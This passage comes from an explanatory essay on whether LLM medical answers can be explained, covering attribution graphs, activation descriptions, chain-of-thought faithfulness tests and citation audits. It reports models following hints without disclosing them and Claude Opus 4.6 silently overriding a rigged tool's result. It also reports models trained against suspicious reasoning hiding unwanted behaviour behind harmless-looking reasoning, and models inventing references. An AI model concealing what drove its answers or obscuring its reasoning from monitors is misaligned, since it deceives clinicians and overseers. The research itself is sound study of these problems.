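The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento, which it would not have done if it had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together.

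### A diagnosis that the prompt did not mention

The medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 mmHg and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

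Features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered, although the word does not appear in the prompt. According to the graph, pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features made the two answers more likely. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, were active at the same time.

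The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off too, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder diagnosis.

This is a causal explanation that a doctor could use. Input attribution might have highlighted "30 weeks" and "162/98", but it would not have revealed the diagnosis that linked the facts to the question. After answering, the model also wrote that the clinical picture strongly suggested preeclampsia, so in this case its stated reason roughly matched the traced cause.

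Another case was less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written reasons included heart attack and unstable angina. In the graph, breathlessness and ankle swelling activated features for heart failure, as they should, but the features for heart attack and angina received only weak input from any listed symptom. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced its question. The trace could neither confirm nor refute the written reasons, although they were fluent and medically sensible.

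Lindsey and colleagues call these textbook cases and warn against concluding that anyone can now trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the result, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95.

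When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before. Carrying the 1 is a good way to check that 95 is right, but it isn't how the model got the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its ability to add comes from adjustments to its parameters, so its explanation may not match how it adds.

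Tracing can also explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

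### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The most important gap is in attention, the step that moves information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The model worked that out in the attention step, which the method keeps fixed. The same problem could arise when a model has to find the right line in the apixaban label in its prompt.

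The transcoder is also inexact, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original steps with the best transcoder, without corrections. Excluding the easiest tokens, this version predicted the same next token as the original model in only 50% of cases.

By default, the graph contains only active features. If a doctor asks why the answer left out a warning about ritonavir, the explanation may lie among tens of millions of inactive features. Researchers can narrow the search by comparing the prompt with a similar one that does produce the warning.

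Each graph explains only one token, and an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand it. The experiments to test it take longer. At that rate, understanding the graphs for every token of a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, although most of the tokens would not be worth tracing. Training the transcoder beforehand is also expensive.

### Internal activity in plain language

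Much of the work in 2026 has tried to replace the graph with ordinary sentences. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of method. Some insert activations into an unmodified LLM and prompt it to describe them, while others train a model to describe them. This training often relies on questions about activations whose content the researchers already know.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a model to describe activations without known answers. They use two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced activations are close to the originals. The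 reproductions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

A description can get a high score without being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The second copy did only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

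The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured causes of the model's output. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

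In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. If a model did the same with a kidney-function calculator, the log would show the call, and the doctor would reasonably assume that the number came from the calculator.

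The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was processing, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more often right, as were statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes. A theme is little help with a dose, because "anticoagulant for an elderly patient" could be accurate whether the model had used today's creatinine or last spring's.

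It is even harder to check what a description implies about the model's reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the describing model may reconstruct the original input from the activations and infer a likely explanation from it. In the case of the pregnant patient, "preeclampsia" might then be the describing model's own diagnosis. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which writes labels for sparse features, has a similar limitation because its test measures whether its labels agree with existing ones, not whether the labels are correct.

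### Fifty patients and four specialists

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to judge explanations built from sparse features. The model they explained uses 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict an outcome such as death in hospital; it does not generate text. Their autoencoder ties each feature to a few measurements and particular hours, so one feature might combine urea, creatinine and urine output on the second day.

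An LLM gave the features clinical names and described the most important ones in a short paragraph for each patient. It wrote another paragraph from individual measurements scored by integrated gradients. Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the two paragraphs for 50 episodes of intensive care. The table gives their majority verdicts and agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

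| Which paragraph is better at | Sparse features | Integrated gradients | Tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Helping to decide what to do next | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Conveying the analysis it was based on | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The specialists preferred sparse features overall on the first two questions, but they agreed on individual patients barely more often than expected by chance. One reason is that they used ties differently. On the last question, one called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. Yeo and colleagues add that when two specialists both picked a side on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time. But all four mostly picked sparse features, so independent votes in those proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time.

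Much of the preference also seems to come from the clinical names. When the researchers removed them in a further test judged by an LLM, sparse features beat integrated gradients by only 24 to 23. When an LLM instead grouped the integrated-gradients results into its own concepts before writing, that version won 39 to 11.

In automated tests, removing the measurements that the sparse features ranked highest changed the prediction more than removing those ranked highest by rival methods, for four of the five models. The features may therefore be more faithful to the model, but the specialists' votes can't establish this, because even on the last question in the table they judged only whether the paragraph matched the analysis behind it, not whether the analysis matched the model.

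### Is tracing the only way?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that some failures can be detected only by looking inside the model. With a hidden shortcut like the one for 36 + 59, the written reasoning can be coherent and the answer correct, so neither reveals the shortcut.

This is convincing if the goal is to know how the model computed an answer, but many practical questions can be answered without knowing that. A developer who suspects that the model bases doses on age alone can submit a thousand invented patients with different weights and creatinine values and compare its doses with the drug label. This would expose the shortcut without access to the model's internals. Barez and colleagues also recommend outside tests for some other failures, such as a model following a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

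Tracing is most valuable when nobody knows which shortcut to test for. But its account may not be faithful, because the substitute model it relies on may work differently from the real one. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

For now, the main users of these explanations are developers, who can use them to find what to repair. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The plain-language descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, and Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer.

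Outside researchers can do similar work on models with public weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained systems for several of these models. A hospital could try these tools if it ran such a model on its own servers and had specialist staff, but not if it only received text from a vendor. Doctors also don't have two hours to trace one word of an answer.

Doctors still need to judge whether the traced steps make medical sense. In the case of a 35-year-old woman who had a sudden severe headache at the gym, the model sensibly suggested asking about neck stiffness, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a particularly likely diagnosis.

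## Does the model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Doctors have no time to trace a model's computation, but they can read the reasons it writes. Many LLMs produce a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning written before or with the answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, and it looks to a reader like an account of how the model reached the answer.

An LLM predicts each token from everything before it, so written reasoning can influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Even then, the reasoning may have no effect, since the model also has the question to work from and might have given the same answer without the intermediate steps.

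### Hints, edits and deletions

Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. One method is to plant a hint, such as adding "the correct dose is 5 mg" to the question about the 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg. If the model switches from 2.5 mg to 5 mg and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that decided the answer.

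Researchers can also delete or falsify a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the Australian version of the case, a male patient can take apixaban because his kidney function is just over 25 mL/min. If a researcher changes the 25 to 15 in the model's written reasoning, a model that relies on that reasoning should advise against the drug. If it still recommends apixaban, either the written number did not affect its answer or the model corrected the error without showing the correction.

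Researchers can also delete a cited fact from the question and ask again. If the reasoning cites the patient's weight but the model recommends the same dose without it, the weight was apparently not necessary for the answer.

These tests became common in 2023. Turpin and colleagues put the correct option in the same position in every worked example. They found that models often chose that position on a new question and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut the model's written reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased its steps, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

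### Three commercial models on 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used hints and deletions to test three commercial models from 2025. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, a collection modeled on the US medical licensing exam.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
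| Correct answers without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

In the deletion test, Afolabi and colleagues had each model give up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as likely evidence that the models often made up their reasons after the fact.

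The deletions removed less information than they seem to. In the published example, a baby has repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which mentioned that the baby had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Because the text still contained this fact, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used it.

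Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, 31% against 5% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers in this test and 92 right ones, so deleting one quotation from every question would correct about 2.5 answers and spoil about 4.6. The net loss is larger for Gemini (2.4 corrected, 8 spoiled) and Claude (2 corrected, 9.5 spoiled). On the whole, the models did better with the quoted facts than without them.

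The hint test is more convincing. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. A model can reasonably follow the hint, since a user who writes this presumably knows the answer, but its explanation should say so. A doctor who read only ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasons would have found a medical argument for B and no sign that the hint had prompted it. Claude's explanations mentioned wrong hints about half the time, but Claude followed those hints in 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned them. No model mentioned the hint when it was right. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions.

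The effect Turpin and colleagues found did not reappear. After three worked examples in which B was always correct, the models wrongly chose B on only 1–2% of the new questions. Results with one kind of cue, or with the models of 2023, evidently don't carry over to other cues or models.

In a separate part of the study, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on a public forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians rated medical accuracy at 4.0 for ChatGPT, 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini. Completeness scores ranged from 4.2 for ChatGPT to 3.0 for Gemini. The lay raters trusted all three about equally, with scores between 3.8 and 4.0, and found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand.

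For ChatGPT, lay raters' trust had almost no correlation with physicians' ratings of accuracy (0.03) but a moderate one with their ratings of logical consistency (0.50). For Gemini, trust rose with the accuracy ratings (0.47). The study had just ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, so these figures are only preliminary evidence that a coherent answer can be trusted without being accurate. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because both groups could judge only the text.

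### How many cited concepts were necessary?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed cited concepts from 150 MedQA questions and tested six models, most of them with public weights. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted the mentions of one concept from the question, asked again, and repeated this for every concept. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of deletions that changed the answer:

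CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of concepts that model m cited for question q, A(q) is the model's answer to the full question, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. If a model cites five concepts and three of the deletions change its answer, it scores 3/5 = 0.6.

On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts proved necessary. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). The score also fell as a model's answers became more consistent over ten repeated runs (correlation −0.466). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct and stable answers by a shortcut and then add plausible reasons.

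Bolla and colleagues' own data suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. The formula counts every change of answer, whatever caused it. They also had each question reworded in three ways meant to keep all the clinical details, and many answers still changed.

| Model | Correct answers | Changed after deletion of a cited concept | Changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
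| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept that the model had called important. The comparison is rough because rewording alters more of the text than a single deletion does, and the LLM that wrote the new versions may have changed some details. Still, the result makes it hard to say how many of the "necessary" concepts the answers really depended on.

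Unstable answers would also produce the other two results. If chance affects the re-runs, with the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 from the earlier dosing example, deleting an irrelevant concept would score 0.42. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it would score only about 0.1. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so wrong answers should score higher even if the reasoning behind them is no more faithful.

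The paper's worked example raises another doubt. In the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, one of the concepts GPT-4o mini cited was DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. This is the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted or why the answer changed.

Bolla and colleagues also report that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The low overlap in concepts may partly reflect differences in wording, since a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3–14% from one run to the next.

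A better design first measures how much the model's output varies when its input stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of predictions of future events, gave a model several news articles and removed one at a time. It also included repeated runs with all the articles in place, so that only changes beyond the usual variation counted. Over 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast and changes in the written reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215. This is firmer evidence of a gap between reasoning and answer, though in a different field.

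### When several findings point to the same answer

Random changes make cited facts look more necessary than they are. Overlapping evidence has the opposite effect, as in the apixaban case, where deleting any one of the three facts leaves the dose unchanged.

This is common in medicine. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough with green sputum, crackles in one lung, a raised white cell count and a shadow on the chest X-ray. A good doctor diagnoses pneumonia and cites all five findings. The doctor would still diagnose pneumonia if any one of the fever, the cough or the raised white cell count were missing. By the formula above, this doctor's faithfulness score could be zero.

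Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and the easier the question, the more of them a model can do without. We would therefore expect low scores on easy, correct answers both from a model that uses the evidence well and from one that recognises the question and ignores most of the evidence. Deleting one fact at a time can't distinguish these two cases. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same point about the study by Afolabi and colleagues.

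The same problem affects tests that remove steps from the reasoning. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if a model has k independent routes to an answer and each is enough by itself, removing one step can break at most 1/k of the routes. With four routes, at least three survive, so the answer can stay the same even if the model used all four. Such redundancy seems to be widespread. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that about 46% of the reasoning could be removed without changing the final answer, and 34% when the model's probabilities also had to stay nearly the same.

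Removing facts in combination would help, because a model that still diagnoses pneumonia without any of the five findings it cited is very unlikely to have relied on them. A researcher could also keep only those five findings and check whether the model still makes the same diagnosis. Giving physicians the same shortened questions would be useful, because a model's score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what a careful physician would score.

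### Does the reasoning register a change?

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, partly address this problem by checking the model's reasoning as well as its answer. They changed clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks, for example by turning "mild" into "severe", adding a negation or altering the patient's age. They then recorded whether the new detail appeared in the reasoning and whether the answer changed.

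In 72.9% of cases, neither happened. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. When the answer stayed the same, only the reasoning could show whether the model had taken the new detail into account.

In one question, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) still discussed acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. Anyone comparing the reasoning with the question could see that it was about a different condition. Other omissions may be harmless, since a short explanation needn't mention a changed age that doesn't affect treatment. The 72.9% includes both kinds of omission, and the rate for individual models ranged from 26% to 96%.

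Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning and let the models continue from it, which left their accuracy about the same. The models were no less accurate when they answered without any written reasoning, so they apparently didn't need it for these questions. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Written reasoning matters least when a model can answer from memory. When a task needs many intermediate results, the model may have to write them down to get the answer right, and some researchers expect the reasoning to be more faithful on such tasks.

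### Is it unfaithful to leave something out?

Barez and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought alone is not an explanation, set four requirements for a faithful one:

- Each step matters to the answer. If the model could write the opposite and reach the same conclusion, the step is irrelevant.
- The answer depends on the reasoning and not on something else, such as a hint.
- The reasoning includes every critical cause of the answer.
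- The steps follow accepted standards, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues are less strict about this one, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning correctly.

The first requirement is too demanding when evidence overlaps. If the model wrote that the 84-year-old's creatinine was normal, age and weight would still justify 2.5 mg. Under this requirement, each of the three facts would be irrelevant, even though together they determine the dose.

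Barez and colleagues also examined how other researchers use chains of thought. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 and used an LLM to sort them by the claims they made. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). The medical sample is small, but the researchers checked by hand how the LLM had sorted these papers.

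In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of that paper. They object that hint tests treat every omission as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that happened in a distributed computation, so an explanation may be incomplete and still describe part of the process correctly.

The researchers first repeated the usual result with three small models. When a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the hint. When the researchers replaced those same explanations with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so the text had influenced the answer even though it left out the hint.

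Next, they separated two ways in which a hint can work. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then affects the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question x after reasoning c. With x_h for the question including the hint and c_h for the reasoning that the model writes when it sees the hint, the two average effects are:

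direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model initially gives the hinted answer with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.25, and using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.40. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning influences the answer.

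Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated 128 explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. For one model, this reached almost 90% with 16 explanations, which they consider a sign that a single explanation is merely incomplete. But the chance rises with k whenever some explanations mention the hint. If 2 of 10 explanations mention it, the chance of finding a mention is 20% when drawing one explanation and 67% when drawing four. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra explanations hardly raised the chance for the small models.

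The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about what to call the result. Barez and colleagues now acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. For a doctor, the danger depends on what the reasoning omits. Suppose the patient's record contains a colleague's mistaken note recommending 5 mg, and the model writes a persuasive case for 5 mg without mentioning the note. By Zaman and Srivastava's measure, that reasoning may well have helped cause the answer, but it would still mislead a doctor who takes it for an independent second opinion.

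*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The method deletes from the question every fact that the explanation does not cite, then asks the model again. The new answer cannot depend on facts that the explanation left out, but the explanation may still cite facts that had no effect. In medicine, the deletions could also be dangerous, because they would remove any relevant fact that the model had overlooked, such as a ritonavir prescription.

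### Editing the reasoning about medical images

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, applied a similar test to two medical models that answer questions about X-rays and scans. They changed one clinical detail in each model's own reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out in advance which answer the edited text implied. The test counted only a switch to that answer, which is stricter than counting any change.

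The result depended on how the researchers inserted the text. When they presented it as evidence in the question, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the text implied in 33.3% of cases. When they put the same text where the model's own reasoning normally appears, it did so in 73.5% of cases. The difference was much smaller for MedGemma, at 55.9% and 61.6%. A researcher using only the first method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning.

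These results are unlikely to be noise. The models ran without random sampling, and rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of the answers. But the models are small, with 7 and 4 billion parameters, and LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words. Reasoning that short, such as "the heart appears enlarged", can come close to stating the answer.

Among the clinical details edited, changing the side of the body had the least effect on the models' answers. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, swapping left and right produced the answer implied by the edit in only 17% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 47% for MedGemma, compared with 86% and 74% for edits to whether a finding was present. The figures for side come from only 29 and 38 questions, but an overall score would hide this weakness, and a mistake about side can lead to an operation on the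 wrong part of the body.

Faithful reasoning also has a drawback, because if the answer depends on the written steps, an error in those steps leads to a wrong answer. When the altered text appeared as evidence in the question, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%.

### Reasoning models

Many recent LLMs are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working, often called thinking, before a separate, shorter reply. In earlier tests, this working was often an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. It mentioned hints that had influenced the answer only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

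Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions from general and scientific exams. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion.

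The most important result for users is that, in a keyword search, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking passages but only about 28.6% of their replies. Young suspects that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the reply. Replies are also much shorter, so ordinary summarising could account for some of the difference. Either way, a doctor whose software displays only the reply misses most of these acknowledgements.

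The percentages also depend on who or what classifies the cases. In related work, Young had three automatic methods classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A small difference between rates reported in different studies is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Baker and colleagues trained models with a penalty for suspicious reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the unwanted behaviour. Developers who want to use the written reasoning as a record should be careful about rewarding a model for how that reasoning looks.

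### What a clinician may infer from a rationale

A written rationale is most useful as an argument that the clinician can check. The clinician can compare the stated facts with the patient's record and the dosing rule with the drug label, even if the model reached the dose in some other way. Similarly, carrying the 1 is a valid way to check 36 + 59 even if the model added the numbers differently. Barez and colleagues accept that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model copied from similar cases, but they worry that it will also encourage too much trust.

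Rubrics can make this checking more systematic. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) suggests rating a response from 1 to 5 on seven aspects: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, temporal reasoning, uncertainty, safety and communication. A wrong dose that could directly harm the patient scores 1 for accuracy, and leaving out an important contraindication lowers the score for completeness. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different raters would agree, and they limit the rubric to "expressed" reasoning because the text can't establish what caused the answer.

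Raters need to check a rationale for omissions as well as errors, because every sentence in it can be correct even if it leaves out a drug interaction that makes the dose unsafe. In their review of existing rubrics, Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues that tested models on five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of those that mattered most for safety.

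A good rationale is weak evidence of what caused the answer. Suppose a doctor thinks the model is equally likely to apply the dosing rule or to go by age alone. A model that applies the rule might name all three facts 95% of the time, and one that goes by age might still name them 90% of the time, because it has learned what a good explanation for this dose looks like. If all three facts appear, the probability that the model applied the rule rises from 50% to only 51%.

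A bad rationale is more informative than a good one. If the model recommends 2.5 mg for the 84-year-old who weighs 72 kg and gives age as the only reason, the doctor can see that this doesn't satisfy the two-of-three rule. If the reasoning mentions a creatinine of 1.7 when the record has 1.1, something has gone wrong in the data or in the model. Either problem is a good reason to reject the advice or at least look up the dose.

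The hint experiments also suggest that doctors should be careful how they phrase questions. If a doctor asks, "I was going to give 5 mg, is that right?", the model may adopt that dose and give medical reasons for it without mentioning that the doctor suggested it. A doctor who wants a second opinion would do better to leave their own answer out of the question, and to remember that the notes in the record may already contain it.

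## Can cited sources serve as the explanation?

A doctor can check a model's reasons against the drug label without knowing what caused the answer. Many medical AI tools try to make such checks easier by citing sources. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the question together with the passages it finds.

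### From question to cited answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a RAG system for dermatology called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant). It works in six steps:

1. In advance, software cuts guidelines, a textbook and case reports into short passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages of similar meaning.
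2. When a question arrives, a language model decides which collections to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
3. The software turns the query into numbers as well and retrieves the 50 closest passages.
4. The language model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If not, it rewords the query to fill the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
5. A ranking program selects the ten most relevant passages.
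6. The answering model receives these ten passages, each with a number. Its instructions are to answer only from them and to list the numbers of those it used.

Simpler RAG systems search once and skip the check in step 4.

In step 6, the model generates the citation numbers just as it generates the rest of its answer, so it can cite a passage that had no influence on that answer. The search can also go wrong. For example, if the software splits the apixaban label in the middle of the dosing rule, the model may receive the sentence about the reduced dose without the criteria for it.

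### Existence, support and use

A citation is worth checking for three separate things: whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model used it. The table applies these checks to possible answers for the 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg.

| What the model does | Source exists | Source supports the dose | Model used the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the label's two-of-three rule and cites the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
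| Picks 2.5 mg because of age alone, then cites the label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misreads the schedule for deep vein clots, recommends 10 mg and cites that schedule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends 2.5 mg and cites a trial that never took place | No | No | No |

The doctor sees the same dose and citation whether the model applied the label's rule or used age alone. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that supports the answer. In their example, a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved page that happens to mention this.

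Even a real source that supports the statement may not fit the patient. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) therefore also ask whether a source is adequate for the user's situation and planned action. The US label supports 2.5 mg for the 84-year-old, but an Australian doctor needs the Australian label, which rules out the drug if the patient is a woman.

### Invented papers and wrong papers

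Some models still invent references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers tried to find every reference that five tools gave in answers about hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. They counted any article they couldn't find as invented. By that standard, DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33, while all 47 from OpenEvidence, a search tool for physicians, were real. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references only mentioned a guideline in general terms, so a reader would not know where to look.

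Real references often contain mistakes too. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic topics had fully correct bibliographic details. Small typing errors counted as mistakes, so many of the other citations may still have led readers to the right paper. The figure doesn't measure whether the papers supported the model's statements.

Models with search tools seem to invent far fewer papers. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave several models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unresolved research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record. But an LLM judge classified 15.9% of the real ones as the wrong paper, and a judge from another model family classified 10.6% that way. In one case, a model reported a roughly correct vaccine efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, but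 the article number it gave belonged to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. A reader who checks only that the link works would miss this error.

### How often do sources support the answer?

The best-known audit of citations in medicine, SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025), uses an LLM to judge whether the web sources a model cites support its answers to medical questions. Its main result, as summarised in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was that half or more of a model's responses were not fully supported. Peng and Feng add that models with retrieval had the problem too.

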